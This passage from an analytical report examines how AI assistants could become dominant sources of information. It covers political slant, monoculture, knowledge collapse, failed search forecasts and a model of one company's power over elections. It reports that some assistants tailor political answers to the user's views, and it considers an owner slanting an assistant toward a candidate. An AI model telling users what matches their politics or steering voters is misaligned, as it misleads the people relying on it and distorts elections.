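Grossman and colleagues made small changes to queries, such as adding a question mark, and compared the wording of the answers. The wording differed more when the retrieved pages differed more, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. Sources clearly affect the wording, but wording doesn't reliably show whether the claims differ, because two answers can make the same claim in different words or use nearly the same words with one number changed.

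### Differences in political slant

Assistants differ on politics. In Grossman and colleagues' study, 33.4 percent of AI Overviews on debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat eating, opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that GPT refused to answer 7 percent of questions about abortion, while five other systems refused between 76 and 100 percent. When the systems took positions, Grok almost never gave liberal answers, while Mistral consistently did.

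Someone who asks both Grok and Mistral may therefore hear two sides, but some assistants adapt their answers to the user. On the study's scale, where low numbers mean opposition to abortion, DeepSeek's answers ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user's politics, and Grok's from 0.07 to 4.05. A strong conservative who asked both could get nearly the same answer twice and take the agreement as confirmation, although both assistants were reflecting her views.

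Assistants can differ in how openly they take sides and still lean the same way. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. GPT usually wrote balanced texts, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote texts that only supported the proposal in question. Yet the chatbots' positions tended to be closest to those of the largest party, the Social Democrats, with only Grok tied between them and the right-wing Moderates.

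### When the other sources use assistants

The argument also counts on newspapers, websites and experts to catch an assistant's mistakes. That gets harder if they use assistants themselves.

Suppose the shop owner's assistant is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and her local newspaper is right 80 percent of the time. If both say that the law doesn't apply to her and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are right is:

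(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.97

If the reporter asked the same assistant, the newspaper adds no evidence and the chance is still 90 percent. The shop owner can't tell these cases apart, because newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots* cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which AI had written all or part of about 9 percent of new articles, most often at small local outlets. But that 9 percent includes articles by reporters who gathered the facts themselves and had an assistant write them up, and such reporters are still fairly independent sources.

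There is little direct evidence so far that assistants' errors have spread to human experts. Spiro looked at 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but their movement toward the true outcomes explained this shift. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

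Spiro also found that people's errors before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors across five subject areas. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the models probably learned their biases from human writing. If so, a newspaper article written before ChatGPT can contain the same mistake as an assistant's answer.

### Monoculture and knowledge collapse

Researchers call it a "monoculture" when many people or companies rely on the same system, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 mathematical model, each user can gain from the shared system while society as a whole loses.

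Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models. Each of up to 20 imaginary companies interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 companies, each using a model picked at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the companies had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuited to the job, so careful human recruiters might also have rejected them.

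Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how a shared assistant affects writing style. In a simple version, each writer ends up at:

(1 − λ)s + λa

Here s is how often a writer would use some phrase without the assistant, a is how often the assistant uses it, and λ is how far the writer moves toward the assistant's rate. If two writers would use the phrase in 20 and 60 percent of their texts, the assistant uses it in 80 percent, and λ is 0.5, they end up at 50 and 70 percent, which halves the gap between them. If the company keeps retraining the assistant on both writers' texts, they end up at 30 and 50 percent. Retraining changes the rate they move toward, but the gap is still 20 points. Personalized assistants can preserve more of the difference. These results concern style and rest on equations and simulated data, so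 they can't show whether people's beliefs converge.

Knowledge collapse is a broader prediction. Peterson, quoted by Peter and colleagues, defines it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. Models repeat common claims more than rare ones, and asking an assistant is easier than visiting a library, so people come across rare claims less often. They then write about those claims less, and the next models train on what they write.

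Hodel and West (2025) tested the last step of this loop in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then retrained the models for ten rounds on their combined output and measured how well they could still predict original text. A single model did best at first but soon got worse. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average, while 16 started badly and improved.

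This shows that collapse can happen and that differences between models can slow it. It doesn't show that having several companies is enough, because Hodel and West created the differences by giving each model separate data, whereas the big companies train on much the same data. The models in the study were also thousands of times smaller than today's assistants. Diversity still helped in a variation where 10 percent of the training text in each round was original, but real companies can add far more new human writing.

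Ghafouri expects a recovery after the narrowing. Once assistants have put ideas from different fields into the same plain terms, people may find those ideas easier to combine, if they work on the answers instead of just accepting them. These are theoretical predictions, not measurements.

The best data on whether models' answers are narrowing suggest that they are becoming more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 models write about 155 topics and grouped the 70 million claims in their answers by meaning. In most model families, newer versions made a wider range of claims than older ones. But every model still made a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results on the same topic, and larger models made a narrower range than smaller ones. Letting models search the web widened the range, more for topics about the United States than for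 those about some other countries. The study measured variety within one model at a time, so it doesn't show how many new claims a person would get by asking a second assistant.

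## When assistants could become the main gatekeepers

Forecasts that AI would replace web search began soon after ChatGPT's release. *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023) reported Paul Buchheit's prediction that chatbots could make typical search engines obsolete within two years. Those two years ended in early 2025, when Google was handling more than 5 trillion searches a year.

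### Gartner's 25 percent

The research company Gartner (2024) made a more cautious forecast in February 2024. It expected "traditional search engine volume" to fall 25 percent by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents. In its public announcement, Gartner didn't define volume, name a starting year or explain how it arrived at 25 percent.

Graphite's *Debunking The Myth That Search Is Dying* has the closest measurements, based on Similarweb's traffic estimates. The four largest search engines had 924.5 billion visits worldwide in 2023 and 915.2 billion in 2025, a fall of 1 percent. Visits from search engines to the 40,000 largest websites in the United States fell 2.5 percent between 2024 and 2025.

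These are two different quantities, and neither is exactly what Gartner forecast. Suppose 100 landlords search for the new tenancy law and 60 open a page. After Google adds an AI summary, only 37 do. Search volume hasn't changed, but visits from search have fallen 38 percent, about the effect Agarwal and Sen measured in their experiment.

Visits to a search engine come closer to Gartner's "volume", but one visit can include several searches, so volume could have fallen while visits held steady if people made fewer searches per visit. In 2024 the average visit to Google covered 6.7 pages. For volume to fall 25 percent this way, that average would have had to drop to about 5.1, and nobody has reported such a drop.

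Gartner's forecast almost certainly failed. Graphite's figures stop at the end of 2025, but even if Gartner meant the end of 2026, visits would have had to fall 24 percent in that one year, and nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google.

The 2.5 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Graphite, which sells search marketing, compared Similarweb's estimates with eight websites' own records and found a median correlation of 0.86. A high correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall when actual traffic does, but they could still misstate the size of a fall. Some of the visits from search also went to assistants. Visits from search to ChatGPT's own website more than tripled from the year before, one of the largest gains.

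The average also hides large losses. Visits from search rose for the ten largest sites and fell most for those ranked between 100 and 10,000. Chegg, a homework site, lost 60 percent. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that news sites fared worse than most, with Google search traffic to more than 2,500 of them falling 33 percent in a year.

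| Quantity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine volume, as Gartner forecast it | By 2026 | −25% |
| Visits to the four largest search engines, worldwide | 2023 to 2025 | −1.0% |
| Visits from search to the 40,000 largest sites, United States | 2024 to 2025 | −2.5% |
| Visits from Google search to 2,500 news sites, worldwide | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |

Search Engine Land reports that mid-sized publishers lost 47 percent of their search traffic and large ones lost 22 percent. Total page views fell only 6 percent, because search had supplied only part of the traffic and other sources, such as direct visits and messaging apps, grew. ChatGPT sent three times as many visitors as before, but less than 1 percent of the total.

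Most people kept using search engines, though Gartner had expected them to leave, and Google began answering their questions itself. A forecast of when assistants will dominate therefore has to account for people who get answers from one without choosing to.

### What forecasters expect now

Growth adviser Kevin Indig predicted in June 2025 that ChatGPT could overtake Google's search traffic by 2030, PPC Land reports. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Even if Google didn't grow, ChatGPT's search-like queries would need to increase fivefold to catch up by the end of 2030, or about 50 percent a year for four years.

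ChatGPT has grown that fast recently, from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion a year later. But five times 1.2 billion is 6 billion, roughly the number of people online. Unless each user asks far more questions, Indig's forecast will hold only if nearly everyone online uses ChatGPT every week.

Prediction platforms disagree, partly because their questions differ. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will Google be supplanted as the top search engine* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2041, with a quarter of the probability before August 2034 and a quarter after late 2052. On a related question from RyanBeck (2025), forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Google's share of search would fall below 85 percent in 2025.

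In May 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI chatbot overtake Google as the most used search engine* gave a 41 percent chance that a single chatbot will handle more searches per month than Google by the end of 2030. The market's description says Google handles over 90 billion searches a month, but Google's own figure of 5 trillion a year is more than 400 billion a month. ChatGPT was receiving about 75 billion messages a month in late 2025, so anyone who relied on the description would have thought it had nearly caught up with Google.

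Neither market deserves much weight. Fourteen people contributed to the Metaculus forecast about Google losing first place, and eight traded on Manifold.

Professional forecasters expect slower growth and a larger role for Google. In *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026*, Elliott and Liu (2026) estimate that about half of online Americans use AI, twice the share of three years ago, and that almost 190 million will use it by 2030. If about 310 million Americans are online, about 155 million use AI now, so the forecast implies growth of less than a quarter over four years. Elliott and Liu also expect Gemini and AI Mode together to have more users than ChatGPT in 2027, with people who use both Google products counted once.

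The University of Oxford reports that 280 media leaders from 51 countries expect visits to publishers' sites from search engines to fall 43 percent over three years, or about 17 percent a year. They seem to expect the decline to slow, because visits fell 33 percent in the past year and would fall 70 percent over three years at that rate.

All these forecasts are about users, searches or visits. None estimates how much of what people learn will come through an assistant.

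### Extending the trend in news use

In the Reuters Institute's surveys, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in early 2025 to 10 percent in early 2026. The simplest forecast is that use will keep rising by three points a year. At that rate, half of the public would use chatbots for news weekly in 2039.

A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used earlier for ChatGPT's growth, gives a much earlier date. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the odds of using a chatbot for news grow by the same factor every year:

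1. In 2025 the odds were 7 to 93, or 0.075.
2. In 2026 they were 10 to 90, or 0.111, which is 1.48 times as high.
3. At 50 percent the odds are 1, which is 9 times the 2026 figure.
4. Multiplying by 1.48 a year reaches 9 after 5.6 years, in late 2031.

The choice of curve therefore moves the date by almost eight years, and two surveys can't show which curve is right. Rounding also affects the date, because the published 7 percent could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5, and the 10 percent anything from 9.5 to 10.5.

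| Change from 2025 to 2026 | Half the public, adding the same number of points a year | Half the public, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% to 10.5% | About 2036 | Early 2030 |
| 7% to 10% | 2039 | Late 2031 |
| 7.5% to 9.5% | 2046 | Late 2034 |

Rounding alone can move the date when the logistic curve reaches 50 percent about a year and a half earlier or three years later. The ceiling, meaning the share of people who will ever get news from chatbots, adds more uncertainty. If it is 60 percent, the curve reaches 50 percent in late 2033, but if it is 40 percent, the curve never gets that high.

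Growth in individual countries differs from the average. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reports that weekly use stayed at 4 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States but doubled to 14 percent in South Korea. The logistic method gives a date of mid-2028 for South Korea and no date for Britain or the United States. With about 2,000 people surveyed in each country, the survey could have missed a rise of about a percentage point, but even a rise of one point a year would leave Britain below 10 percent in 2031.

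The American figure is especially hard to reconcile with either extrapolation. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so lack of access can't be what keeps them from using chatbots for news. Tobitt reports that people take up chatbots for news mainly where they already get news through search engines, social media and other platforms, and less where they go directly to news sites.

Among people under 35, 16 percent use chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of everyone else. Even if everyone used them at the younger group's rate, the total would reach only 16 percent, so the aging of today's young people won't by itself lead most people to use chatbots for news.

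Weekly use of AI to look for information in general more than doubled in the year before the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, to 24 percent, and reached 38 percent in the 2026 edition, which covers more countries. Both methods of extrapolation reach 50 percent within a year of the 2026 survey, so assistants could be dominant in reach in 2027. The change in countries makes this date uncertain, but even at half the pace, weekly use would reach 50 percent in 2028.

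The second standard, being most people's main source, is much further off for news. Tobitt reports that the share of people who mainly get their news from social media and video networks rose from 22 to 30 percent in five years. If AI chatbots grew at the same pace from their current 1 percent, they would be the main news source for about 9 percent of people in 2031.

### A model with three factors

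Reach and influence have to be combined to estimate how much power one company could have. A simple way is to multiply three numbers:

**one company's attention share = share of people who use assistants for information × fraction of those people's sources that assistants make up × the company's share of assistant use**

Suppose half of all landlords use assistants, assistants are one of every four sources those landlords rely on, and ChatGPT accounts for 60 percent of assistant use. ChatGPT's attention share is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 7.5 percent. The formula assumes that people who rely heavily on assistants don't favor one company more than light users do. If the heaviest users mostly choose ChatGPT, as the figures for time and sessions suggest, its true share would be higher.

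For political news, today's numbers are small. About 40 percent of people use assistants to get information, but only about 10 percent get news from them, or one user in four. Kennedy and Prat found that the average person in their 2017 survey followed 7.4 news sources. Somebody who adds an assistant to those has 8.4 sources, so the assistant makes up 12 percent. Averaged over all users of assistants, including the three quarters who don't ask about news, that falls to 3 percent. With 57 percent of assistant use, ChatGPT's attention share is:

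0.40 × 0.03 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7 percent

The estimate combines surveys from different countries and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even doubled, it would be far below Facebook's share of Americans' attention to news in 2017, which was 5.8 percent.

An assistant matters more where people follow fewer sources. Americans followed 6.6 sources on average and Britons 4.3. If people used all their sources equally, an assistant added to these would account for about 13 percent of the average American's use and 19 percent of the average Briton's.

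### Three scenarios for 2031

The scenarios below apply the model to political news in early 2031, five years after the latest Reuters Institute survey. The inputs are assumptions chosen to cover a plausible range.

In the slow scenario, assistants continue to supplement other sources. Half of the public uses them for information, assistants make up a tenth of those users' news sources, and competition cuts the leading company's share to 40 percent.

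In the middle scenario, 70 percent of people use assistants, slightly more than the 66 percent of Americans under 30 who use chatbots today. Assistant users in this scenario have dropped some newspapers and broadcasters, so assistants make up a quarter of their sources. The leading company has half the market.

In the fast scenario, AI answers are built into search engines, phones and cars, and 90 percent of people use them. Half of what those people learn about politics comes this way, and one company provides 60 percent of the answers.

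The last two columns of the table give Kennedy and Prat's power index, the largest vote margin that the company could overturn.

| Scenario | Use assistants for information | Assistants' fraction of users' sources | Leading company's share | Its attention share | Power index, everyone naive | Power index, a quarter naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 3% | 57% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
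| Slow | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 70% | 25% | 50% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Fast | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% | 37% | 7.2% |

If a quarter of voters are naive, the leading company could turn a defeat of 50.2–49.8 into a tie in the slow scenario, 51.1–48.9 in the middle one and 53.6–46.4 in the fast one. In the fast scenario, its attention share would exceed the 21 percent that Tamedia, the leading news company in Switzerland, had in 2017.

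These figures are upper limits, and fewer than a quarter of voters may be open to manipulation. If about 91 percent are immune, as Prat's work on American media suggested, the index falls to 2.5 percent in the fast scenario and 0.8 percent in the middle one. Even 0.8 percent could decide a close election, but only if the company used all its influence to support one candidate and nobody responded.

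The trend in news use offers a check on the scenarios. If the share of people using chatbots for news grows by three points a year, it will reach 25 percent by early 2031. On the logistic curve, it will reach 44 percent. The slow scenario gives assistants 5 percent of all attention to news (0.5 × 0.1). That is plausible under either projection, since it would require 25 percent of people to use assistants as one of five sources, or 44 percent to use them as one of nine.

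The middle scenario requires assistants to hold 17.5 percent of all attention. To reach that share, they would have to make up 40 percent of the sources of everyone who used them for news on the logistic path, or 70 percent on the straight-line path. People would have to drop a lot of other sources, and so far there's little sign of that.

The fast scenario requires assistants to supply 45 percent of the news people get. On the logistic path, 44 percent of people use assistants for news, which wouldn't be enough even if they got all their news that way. The fast scenario could happen only if AI answers also reached people who had never chosen a chatbot for news, most likely through search.

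For political news in 2031, the slow scenario is therefore the most likely of the three, the middle one is possible, and the fast one would require companies to change how they deliver news. For practical questions, assistants could take a much larger share of attention sooner, because many people have only one source for them. If 70 percent of landlords used assistants and had no other source on the exemption for small landlords, a company with half the market would be the only source on that point for 35 percent of all landlords. If a quarter of those landlords were naive, a wrong answer would mislead about 88 in every 1,000 landlords, compared with 22 under the middle scenario's usual mix of sources.

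### The factor that matters most

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the attention share, so how much each one matters depends on how far it could realistically vary. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range from slow to fast | Leading company's attention share |
|---|---|---|
| People who use assistants for information | 50% to 90% | 6.3% to 11.3% |
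| Assistants' fraction of users' sources | 10% to 50% | 3.5% to 17.5% |
| Leading company's share | 40% to 60% | 7.0% to 10.5% |

The fraction of people's sources that assistants replace makes by far the biggest difference, but it is also the input with the worst data. Companies announce their user numbers, and firms such as Similarweb estimate market shares every month, but no regular survey records which sources people have dropped since they started using an assistant.

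Some indirect signs suggest that the fraction could rise. Tobitt reports that between 2021 and 2026, the share of people who get news from television fell from 64 to 52 percent, and the share who use news websites and apps fell from 63 to 51 percent. The share who get news only from platforms, such as social media, doubled to 12 percent. Few of these people gave up other news sources because of ChatGPT, but people who start using an assistant now have, on average, fewer other sources than they would have had in 2021.

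The share of voters who are naive matters almost as much. Raising it from a quarter to all of them multiplies the power index by about four in the slow and middle scenarios and by five in the fast one. Researchers can at least study this in experiments, as Yazan and colleagues did.

### Three companies that fail separately or together

The leading company's share matters when the danger comes from inside that company, for example if its owner orders the assistant to favor a candidate. It doesn't matter when all assistants make the same mistake. Kennedy and Prat's index also applies to a group of sources that act together, and their attention shares can be added as long as no person's attention is counted twice. The group's share is then the proportion of people who use assistants times the fraction of their sources that are assistants, regardless of who runs them.

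Suppose three companies of equal size serve the whole market. The table compares the power of one of them with that of all three pushing in the same direction.

| Scenario | One company, everyone naive | All three together, everyone naive | One company, a quarter naive | All three together, a quarter naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.7% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Middle | 6.2% | 21% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
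| Fast | 18% | 82% | 3.9% | 12.7% |

Independent companies can also cancel each other out. If each of the three leans toward candidate A or B at random, all three lean the same way only one time in four. Otherwise, two of them roughly cancel and the net push is about that of one company. The average push is one and a half times that of a single company, half of what it would be if all three always leaned together.

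Real assistants are probably somewhere in between. Their errors are correlated, but a company that deliberately slants its own assistant doesn't change its rivals' assistants. The table's single-company columns are therefore a better guide to the danger from an owner, and the columns for all three companies are a better guide to the danger from a bias that every model learned from the same web pages. Splitting up the market leader would reduce the danger from an owner but do almost nothing about the shared bias.

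### What could change the forecast

Google still withholds AI Overviews from some searches for breaking news. If it showed them on those searches too, they could reach many times the 4 percent of people in Britain who use chatbots for news each week. Much of the difference between the slow and fast scenarios therefore depends on Google's settings. The change would also raise Google's share of AI answers and lower ChatGPT's.

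**Agents that read for the user.** An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as reading someone's newspapers each morning and summarizing them. If one in ten assistant users in the middle scenario had an agent do all their reading, the average fraction of sources would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent, and the leading company's attention share would rise from 8.8 to 11.4 percent.

Publishers that block assistants could make them less useful for news and slow their growth. Blocking may have less effect on other questions, because The Next Web reports that only 6.8 percent of ChatGPT's answers cite a web source, although that is more than five times the share a year earlier. Blocking can also backfire, because a publisher that loses visitors from both search and assistants may have to close, which leaves its readers with fewer alternatives. Visits to news sites fell 5 percent over the year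 in Similarweb's data, and news was the only major category of website to decline.

**Legal remedies.** Court orders and competition law mainly affect the leading company's share of the assistant market. If they cut that share from 50 to 35 percent in the middle scenario, the company's share of attention would fall from 8.8 to 6.1 percent. The total for all assistants would stay at 17.5 percent, so errors the assistants have in common would do as much harm as before. Rules that give publishers more control, or that require assistants to show links more clearly, might also affect people's other sources.

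**Loss of trust.** A scandal or a series of serious mistakes could reduce both the number of users and the number who believe what they read. If both fell by a fifth in the middle scenario, the power index with a quarter naive would drop from 2.2 to 1.4 percent. The drop would be smaller if mostly sceptical people left, because the remaining users would be more trusting on average. Trust already varies widely. Tobitt reports that 6 percent of people in Britain trust AI chatbots' answers, compared with 20 percent worldwide.

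Advertising may make users distrust assistants. The share of American ChatGPT conversations that included an ad rose from 14 percent in May 2026 to 26 percent in June, according to The Next Web, though 65 percent of users kept chatting after seeing one. Some young people are also avoiding AI. People aged 18 to 24 make up 33 percent of those who use a version of the DuckDuckGo search engine without AI features, about twice their share of all web users. But most of the recent growth in AI use has come from people over 45, which suggests that adoption doesn't depend only on the young.

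### Signs to watch

The Reuters Institute surveys people every January and February, so its early 2028 results could show which path chatbot use is following well before 2031. The thresholds below for weekly news use come from extending the current trend. Adding three points a year gives 16 percent in 2028, and the logistic curve gives just under 20 percent. If weekly use grew worldwide as fast as it did in South Korea last year, it would reach about 34 percent. Most of the other thresholds are rougher.

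| Sign | Latest figure | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly use of chatbots for news, early 2028 | 10% | 16% or less | About 20% | 30% or more |
| People who call AI their main source of news, early 2028 | 1% | 2% or less | About 4% | 10% or more |
| Fall in search visits to news sites, late 2025 to late 2028 | 33% in the previous year | Less than 43% | 43% to 70% | More than 70% |
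| AI summaries for breaking news in Google search | Often switched off | Still rare | Common in some countries | Standard in most countries |
| Leading company's share of people's main assistant | 58% | Below 45% | About 50% | 60% or more |

Search visits to news sites could collapse while few people call AI their main source, because someone who reads an AI summary on Google may name Google, or the newspaper the summary cites, as their source. Researchers should therefore look at traffic and surveys together. If visits from search keep falling by a third every year while chatbot use for news barely changes, that would suggest AI is reaching people through search rather than through assistants they chose.

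If weekly use of chatbots for news stays at 4 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States through 2028 while general chatbot use keeps rising, the worldwide extrapolations will look much weaker, at least for countries where people are used to visiting news sites directly. If news use doubles in both countries instead, the low 2026 figures will look more like a delay in adoption.

The most useful sign would be how many other sources assistant users still follow, which nobody publishes yet. A typical user has about nine other sources for every assistant in the slow scenario, three in the middle scenario, and one in the fast scenario. The Reuters Institute already asks people which news sources they used in the past week, so it could compare the answers of people who use chatbots for news with those of similar people who don't. Following the same people from year to year would be better,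 because it would show whether they dropped sources after taking up an assistant or had fewer to begin with.
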